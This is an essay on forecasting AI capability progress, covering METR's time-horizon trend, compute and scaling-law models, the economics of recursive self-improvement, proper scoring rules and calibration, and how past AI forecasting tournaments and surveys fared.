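Lifland is right that a decision about law school involves some view of the future, even if nobody writes it down. Publishing the code also let critics find errors that would have stayed hidden in an intuition. But the least bad model can still give inaccurate probabilities. A figure that fell from 55% to 30% after corrections was much less certain than it looked, and someone who had planned around the 55% would have had good reason to complain.

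After the dispute, the two sides still disagreed about the shape of the curve. In a longer reply around the end of 2025, the forecasters said they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight, although their new model gave later dates overall. The new model kept the same type of curve, with each doubling now taking about 8% less effort than the last in the median case. Lifland had tried other functions that might match his intuitions better, but found none that was comparably simple.

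## What knowledge of causes adds to a trend

People have often predicted events well from patterns whose causes they didn't know. By the middle of the first millennium BC, Babylonian astronomers had noticed that eclipses of the Moon tend to repeat after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. They used this cycle, which astronomers now call the *saros*, to list the dates when an eclipse was possible. As far as their surviving texts show, they didn't know that the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses.

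In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used the records of births and deaths in the city of Breslau to work out a fair price for a life annuity (a yearly payment until death) at each age. Nobody yet knew that germs cause disease, but Halley's prices would still be fair as long as death rates stayed roughly the same.

Moore's law is a more recent case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades, even though nobody in 1975 could have explained how engineers would make the chips of 2005.

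### Where a pattern stops

A pattern alone isn't enough to work out how long it will last. Lunar eclipses, for example, repeat in series, about 6,585 days apart. They happen only when the full moon is near one of the two points where the Moon's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon goes through 223 full moons in 6,585.32 days and returns to the same crossing point 242 times in 6,585.36 days. Because of this difference, the full moon shifts slightly relative to the crossing point with each eclipse in a series, and after 12 to 15 centuries it is too far away to be eclipsed. Someone who knew only the 6,585-day cycle would keep predicting eclipses after the series had ended, but someone who knows the mechanism can calculate when it will end.

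For many years the clock speed of processors rose about as regularly as the number of components on a chip, and nobody could have told from the two charts alone which trend would stop. Intel's desktop processors passed 3 gigahertz in 2002, but twenty years later the fastest were only about twice as fast, while the number of components had kept growing. Heat limited the clock speed. Smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could speed them up without overheating the chip. Then the transistors became so small that they leaked current, and the voltage could hardly fall any further.

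Norton, the critic of ignorance priors, argues in "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003) that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal rule, justify extending a pattern. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't conclude that all wax does, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, so only the chemistry explains why the first is better. This also helps with grue emeralds, since an emerald gets its colour from traces of metal that don't depend on when somebody first examines it.

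Critics reply that a fact such as "elements have uniform properties" needs evidence too, and that this evidence must also come from extending a pattern. Norton accepts this but thinks such facts support one another without a single foundation. His critics object that the facts still need justification. A forecaster can use the theory without settling that dispute, because it replaces "Will the trend continue?" with questions that people can investigate. For the time horizon, a forecaster would ask whether companies will keep increasing their computing power at the past rate, and whether more computing power will keep lengthening the horizon.

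### The Lucas critique

A pattern can also fail because people act on it. In the 1770s the French crown sold life annuities at the same price for buyers of every age. An annuity could depend on the life of someone other than its owner, so bankers in Geneva bought large numbers of them on the lives of healthy young girls. The crown paid for far longer than it would have on the lives of ordinary middle-aged buyers. The price had changed whose lives the annuities depended on, even though death rates in the population had stayed the same.

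In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some advised governments to accept more inflation in return for more jobs. But the relation depended partly on people not expecting the inflation. Once a government adopted the policy, workers and companies would expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear. Lucas concluded that a relation fitted under one policy is a poor guide to outcomes under another, unless the economist knows how people's behaviour would change.

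The time horizon trend comes from a period when AI companies spent more every year and mostly released their best models soon after finishing them. It contains no evidence about what happens when governments restrict training or companies stop.

### From dates to computing power

The simplest forecasts extend a trend without considering its causes. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By their rough conversion, a 167-hour horizon is about 1.1 units above GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. At 0.55 units a year, the best model reaches that level around August 2027. The fast end of the interval gives March 2027 and the slow end gives January 2028, just too late for the question to resolve "yes". Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

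The most obvious driver is computing power, or compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the trend if the growth of compute slowed. They assumed that the time horizon H depends on training compute T multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, which measures how much a company gets out of each unit of compute. They also assumed that A improves through experiments, which use compute E:

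dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If H is proportional to (A × T)^γ, and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then

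growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The coefficient of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the horizon's growth rate and doubles its doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. Within each family, the horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute. The evidence is limited because there were only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the curves flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

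They then used OpenAI's reported projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Their model put a one-month (167-hour) horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. This is weaker evidence for a "no" than it seems, because it depends on the slow growth they measured between 2019 and 2025. If the record horizon doubles every 131 days, it passes 167 hours in June 2027, before the slowdown starts.

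### From computing power to training loss

Researchers have studied the effect of compute most carefully for *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. They score it by its *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula of this form:

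L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A formula like this is a *scaling law*. With the published values, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text has a loss of about 1.94, so it typically gives the piece that actually comes next a probability of about 14%. Doubling both the parameters and the text takes about four times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.89, which raises that probability to about 15%.

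A scaling law is better than a date trend, because a forecaster can use it to calculate what happens if a company trains a bigger model or runs out of text. But the law is also a fitted pattern. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) tried to derive such laws. They treated the training examples as points scattered over a surface with d dimensions, and assumed that a network handles a new example by filling in between the nearest of them. With D training examples, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest one is proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and about 1,000 times in ten.

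If the right answer changes smoothly from one example to the next, the model's error on a new example shrinks as a power of the distance to the nearest training example. More data shortens that distance, so the loss falls as a power of D, the number of training examples, and falls more slowly for data with more dimensions. Bahri and colleagues also found that if developers keep the model's size fixed and add ever more data, the loss approaches a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D for any kind of data.

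Networks trained on artificial data followed the predicted relation between the exponent and the number of dimensions. The match was less clear on standard image collections. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three rival explanations of scaling laws and describes the causes of these laws as poorly understood. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it was still unclear how the theories apply to large language models.

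Even a partial theory can show a forecaster where to be careful. Bahri and colleagues found that changing the input data strongly affected the exponent, while merging the categories that a network had to recognise did not affect it. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2026 and 2032, developers will run out of high-quality public text written by people. If they replace it with text written by AI, the old exponent may no longer apply.

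### From training loss to abilities

People care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and its abilities are much harder to predict, even when the loss is known. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

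The results also depended on seemingly minor details. Two research groups trained models on the same collection of web text, but on a test of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily while the other's improved and then declined. Among other differences, the groups gave their models different numbers of answers to choose from.

Later in 2025, researchers at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from training compute:

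−ln Q = k/T^α.

Suppose a model gets 50% on a test, and α is such that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. The formula predicts 71% with ten times the compute and 84% with a hundred times. Krajewski and colleagues fitted k and α to their smaller training runs, separately for each of twelve popular benchmarks, and then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was nearly six, on a set of school mathematics problems.

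The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout, which removes much of the variation that Lourie and colleagues found. They also fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five points better than guessing. The formula therefore describes how an ability grows once it has appeared, but can't predict when a model that scores no better than guessing will start to improve.

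The extrapolation is also short. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 6.7-fold increase takes about 15 months. Even the largest Apple run used roughly a five-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

Work in 2026 has mostly looked for better predictors than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the usual method for assuming that average loss contains all the relevant information and that accuracy follows one fixed S-shaped curve. The paper instead trains a second neural network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual pieces of text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical loss can have substantially different abilities. It tests other predictors over an 18-fold increase in compute within a training run.

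A forecaster can say quite a lot about the loss of a model with ten times the compute, but does not yet have a comparable law for predicting whether it could do a month of programming. The benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, and recent models owe much of their ability at long tasks to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Companies have published very little about how that stage scales.

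### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that only compute limits research. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, better AI could produce better algorithms, which would produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when this loop would be strong enough to keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or compute. (Parker Whitfill is an author of both papers.) Their condition multiplies three quantities:

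(return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product of the three quantities is above 1 if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

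To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to another 0.6%, which would lead to less than 0.4%, and so on until the effect died out. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

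Their conclusion depends heavily on the growth rates they assume, though. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that rate instead of threefold raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

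The 9% is also an average. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times that level over the last six. The recent gain would be about 18% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain has been rising. Two of them, writing about the paper for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

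An acceleration could also end. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. The total falls only to 55% of the original, and it could not fall below 50% even if that stage needed no compute. Some better algorithms may also help only when developers have more compute, in which case the loop would still depend on the supply of chips.

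Progress might speed up only on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. That would not transform the whole economy, but it could still be enough for a "yes", because METR's tasks are mostly of this kind.

The trend line can't show whether the loop is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and derives a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, improvements build on one another. An epidemic can be growing while cases are still few, and the number for AI could likewise pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast is therefore compatible with both a loop that keeps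 getting stronger and a single large boost from coding tools.

### Shortages, pauses and conditional forecasts

Compute could grow more slowly if companies run out of money, electricity or places to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Companies can also decide to pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. A pause at one company may have little effect on the one-month question, because another company can set the record.

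The table shows how much such a change could matter if it came in January 2027. It assumes that the record starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days until the end of that year.

| Change in January 2027 | Record reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Progress becomes 1.9 times as fast | March 2027 |
| No change | June 2027 |
| Growth of compute halves | December 2027 |
| All leading companies pause for eight months | February 2028 |
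| Compute stops growing | Never |

The rows about compute use Whitfill and colleagues' model, and would be too pessimistic if AI researchers could make up for missing chips. These rows also depend on the starting value. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours, halving the growth of compute would delay the date to August 2028.

Each row is a conditional forecast, and an overall probability needs a weight for each condition. Suppose someone gives "no change" a probability of 55%, faster progress 20%, a compute slowdown 15% and a long pause 10%, and thinks the chances of a "yes" in these cases are 80%, 95%, 50% and 5%. The overall probability is

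0.55 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.71.

A reader who thinks a long pause is 30% likely rather than 10%, but accepts everything else, can reduce the other three probabilities in proportion and get 56%. The calculation doesn't make the political judgement any easier, but it separates disagreements about politics from disagreements about AI, which a single figure of 71% would not.

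### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some of these conditions depend on the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which the semiconductor industry used as the baseline for its official plans. Companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies have done something similar with scaling laws. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they extrapolated these laws and invested heavily in chips, and the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

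A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. For example, a confident forecast of a one-month horizon might alarm a government enough to restrict training.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can often be accurate even if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability p for "yes" makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.5p, because higher forecasts cause more alarm. A forecaster who ignored this effect would publish 90%, and the true probability would fall to 45%. But if they published 60%, the true probability would be 0.9 − 0.3, which is also 60%. A forecast that matches the true probability in this way always exists if the public's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

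If people react suddenly to a forecast, there may be no probability that stays correct once it is published. For example, if a government would ban large training runs whenever the published forecast was 70% or more, the true probability might be 90% when the forecast is below 70% and 20% otherwise, so no published number would be right. One person's forecast rarely has so much influence, but the effect is more serious when companies, investors and officials all rely on the same METR chart. A forecaster would then need to know how these people react to forecasts, which the chart can't show.

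### Does a forecast need a mechanism?

A forecaster can give a justified probability without knowing the mechanism. The Babylonians and Halley did not know it, but they had many past cases and fairly stable conditions, and their predictions were useful. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast asteroids, which scientists can model, with AI, which scientists can't. The contrast can suggest that a justified probability requires a known mechanism, but Narayanan and Kapoor also accept estimates from past cases.

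The range of conditions a record covers matters more than its length. After what happened to clock speeds, it is also hard to defend the view that a long and regular record is enough. The saros had continued through wars, famines and changes of dynasty, none of which affects the Moon. METR's record covers about seven years, and compute grew quickly throughout. Another ten years of quick growth would lengthen the record but provide no evidence about what happens when compute growth slows.

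Forecasters can often find out whether the conditions behind a trend will last, even if they don't understand the whole mechanism. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them, so forecasters can estimate next year's compute without knowing how a network learns to program. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute as highly robust, scaling laws as moderately robust and predictions of specific dates as the least reliable of the three. This is roughly the order one would expect if each step from compute to scaling laws to dates adds something that nobody can derive.

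A forecaster can give reasons for extending part of the trend to the end of 2027. Much of the compute for that year depends on decisions that companies have already made, although they could still choose to stop training. There is much weaker support for expecting this compute to produce models that can do month-long tasks, because no model had reliably completed such tasks when METR fitted its trend. A forecast for 2035 has to extend the link between compute and ability much further, and it also depends on investments and laws that nobody has decided on yet.

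## How forecasts are checked against outcomes

The one-month question will have an answer by the end of 2027. But a single answer is weak evidence about whether 60% was a good forecast, so people check forecasters' records over many questions.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This can be easy to achieve. Suppose 40 out of 100 questions turn out to have the answer "yes", and Ann gave every question 40%. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help distinguish the questions with the answer "yes" from the others.

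Ben gave 70% to 50 of the questions, and 35 of those turned out "yes". He gave 10% to the other 50, and 5 of those did. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Statisticians call this separation *resolution*. (It has nothing to do with the "resolution" of a question, which is the moment its answer becomes known.)

A prompt for language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes calibration and resolution as the two key components of the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result. To separate them, group the forecasts by their stated probability. If n_k of the N forecasts gave the probability f_k, a share o_k of those events happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened, then

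Brier score = Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first sum measures miscalibration and the second measures resolution. The last term depends only on the questions. A third forecaster, Cleo, gives every question a probability 20 percentage points higher than Ben's.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
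| Ann | 40% to all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 70% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 90% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Cleo is badly calibrated but still beats Ann, and anyone who knew her habit could subtract 20 points from her forecasts to get Ben's. The last term is also why scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only 5% of the answers were "yes", someone who always said 5% would score 0.0475 without knowing anything else about the questions.

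### Scores that reward honesty

For a single question, the Brier penalty is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The *logarithmic score* is ln p if the answer is "yes" and ln(1 − p) if it is "no", and a higher score is better.

Suppose a forecaster's credence in "yes" is 60% and they consider reporting some other probability r. By their own lights, the expected Brier penalty is

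0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = (r − 0.6)² + 0.24,

which is smallest when r is 0.6. The expected logarithmic score is 0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r). Its slope is 0.6/r − 0.4/(1 − r), which is positive below 0.6 and negative above it, so this score is also best at 0.6.

| Probability reported | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
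| 60% | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −∞ | 0.40 |

A score is *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected result. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. Even a proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters want a good average score. If a tournament with 400 entrants pays only the winner, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating.

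Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the logarithmic score encourages people to exaggerate small risks. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they argue that a forecaster who is unsure about a risk should choose the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they make the weaker claim that the best probability to report is the mean of the range, whereas what people intuitively mean by their true belief may be closer to the median.

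The mean of a person's opinion about a risk can be much higher than the median. If the opinion is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 1%, the median is one in 10,000 and the mean is about one in 900. But on de Finetti's account the mean is the person's credence, so they aren't exaggerating when they report it to improve their expected score.

### The well-calibrated Bayesian

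In "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982), Philip Dawid asked whether coherent people should expect to be calibrated. He imagined a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, sees what happens, and updates by Bayes' rule before the next forecast. Someone then selects some of the days, such as all those with a forecast near 70%, using only information available at the time of each forecast.

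Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain that, if the selection goes on forever, the share of rainy days will approach the average forecast. The main idea of the proof is quite simple:

1. For each selected day, write 1 for rain or 0 for no rain, and subtract the forecast.
2. By the forecaster's own probabilities, this difference has an average of zero, whatever happened on earlier days. The differences are therefore uncorrelated.
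3. No difference has a variance above 1/4, so the average of n differences has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000.

This theorem is about what coherent forecasters believe, and doesn't show that they *will* be calibrated. If it rained exactly when the forecast chance of rain was below 50%, every forecaster would be miscalibrated, however coherent. Weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way, but governments and companies might.

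Dawid thought the theorem had destructive implications for the theory of coherence. People are often overconfident, and a sensible person would admit that they might be too. But a coherent forecaster has to give zero probability to being miscalibrated forever, and so cannot allow for it. In practice, forecasters who find that only half of the events they gave a 70% chance happen should conclude that something is wrong with the assumptions behind their forecasts, even though those assumptions ruled this out.

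The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each result before making the next forecast. People who forecast AI progress often answer dozens of questions in one sitting and wait a year for the results, which may all depend on the same thing. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. For each of 20 benchmark thresholds, they think AI has an 80% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. They should then forecast 60% for each threshold. But AI will probably pass about 16 of them or about 8, and the forecaster will look badly miscalibrated either way.

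In this example, the share of thresholds passed varies as much as it would with about five independent questions. Adding more questions barely reduces this variation, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only six independent ones.

### What a good record establishes

On the subjective account, a good record can give other people a reason to adopt a forecaster's probability, but it can't show that the probability was correct, because there is no correct probability for it to match. Suppose you consider the next question exchangeable with the earlier ones to which the forecaster gave 70%. If about 70% of those events happened, your own credence should end up near 70%.

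For a frequentist, a probability is the frequency of "yes" outcomes in a reference class. If the class is the questions to which Ben gave 70%, the probability is 70%, because 70% of them turned out "yes". But each of those questions also belongs to the class of questions to which Ann gave 40%, and 40% of that class turned out "yes". Both forecasters are calibrated, even though they disagree about every question. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which is Ben's if 50 questions are enough.

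Both accounts work only if the new question resembles the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land on Earth within a year. The forecaster's record on elections would not persuade anyone to take this prediction seriously.

Even on familiar questions, one season of forecasts may not show which of two good forecasters is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, a statistically significant gap. The number of shared questions is also modest. In the season before summer 2026, the professionals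 answered only 99 of the 297 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

Forecasters who do well on one kind of question may not do well on another kind about the same subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI programs now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but a test about a year earlier found the programs significantly worse at conditional ones. Most serious forecasts about AI policy are conditional, since they concern what happens if governments or companies take some action.

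### Forecasts from 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for its wide range of extinction estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, renewable energy and weapons.

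The AI results surprised nearly everyone. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to these results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
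| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But better language models helped with all of them. If one burst of progress caused all four, the joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. That is still a large error, but a single mistake about the speed of progress could explain it.

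Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating progress, and experts did worse than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. That overall score is little help in choosing between them for advice about AI, because the experts' advantage on AI progress disappears when it is averaged with the other questions.

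Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat extending the trend. This somewhat supports extending METR's trend for the one-month question, although most of the evidence comes from subjects other than AI.

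The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-term risk were more credible. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

### A survey for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a later survey, in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Participants could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

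| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
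| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.)

The last column averages 77%, close to the 80% that good calibration would require. But that average is based on only seven outcomes, no matter how many people gave intervals. Seven questions are also too few for any one participant to learn much about their own calibration. If the questions were independent, a participant's perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would contain all seven outcomes 21% of the time, and four or fewer 15% of the time.

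This survey also did not show whose long-term views were better. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast the research benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether progress on those tests will lead to AI that can do most jobs.

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. Weeks later she forecast METR's 2026 time horizons, and she soon called that forecast much too conservative. One case proves little, but it is a reason for caution about relying on a single good year.

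### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best AI score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

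The benchmark's problems change, so the 33% score applies to those from the third quarter of 2025, and later sets may be harder. A reader commented on the same post that there were only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time. If ten such models tried independently, at least one would solve five or more 39% of the time. The forecast was about the best score, so luck could explain part of the apparent underestimate, though probably not most of it.

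In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

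These forecasts can be scored only if METR can measure the outcome. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", so it could be within Cotra's range of about 15 to 40 hours or above it. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Forecasters who predict further ahead than that may never find out how accurate they were.

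Organisers sometimes handle vague or distant questions by asking forecasters to predict how other people will answer them. The LEAP panel's first survey asked what share of its members would later say that AI was progressing in a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. It corrected this after objections from readers of the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A predicted share of answers can differ from the probability of the scenario, because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also certain that those members will be wrong.

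A related method, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked well for forecasts about Covid policies. But they doubt that more effort makes extinction forecasts more accurate, and they expect participants to stay near the published medians of earlier tournaments.

### Grading AI 2027

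The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compares the project's own predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, it estimates how fast the world moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, it estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the 15 predictions. It comes from averaging within categories and then across them. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer 65% because seven of the predictions were about computing power, and their main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power can achieve. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if they had chosen the weights before seeing the results.

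AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that the forecasters had published by mistake. So progress on the time horizon looked on time or well behind schedule depending on whether a reader compared it with the model or the graph.

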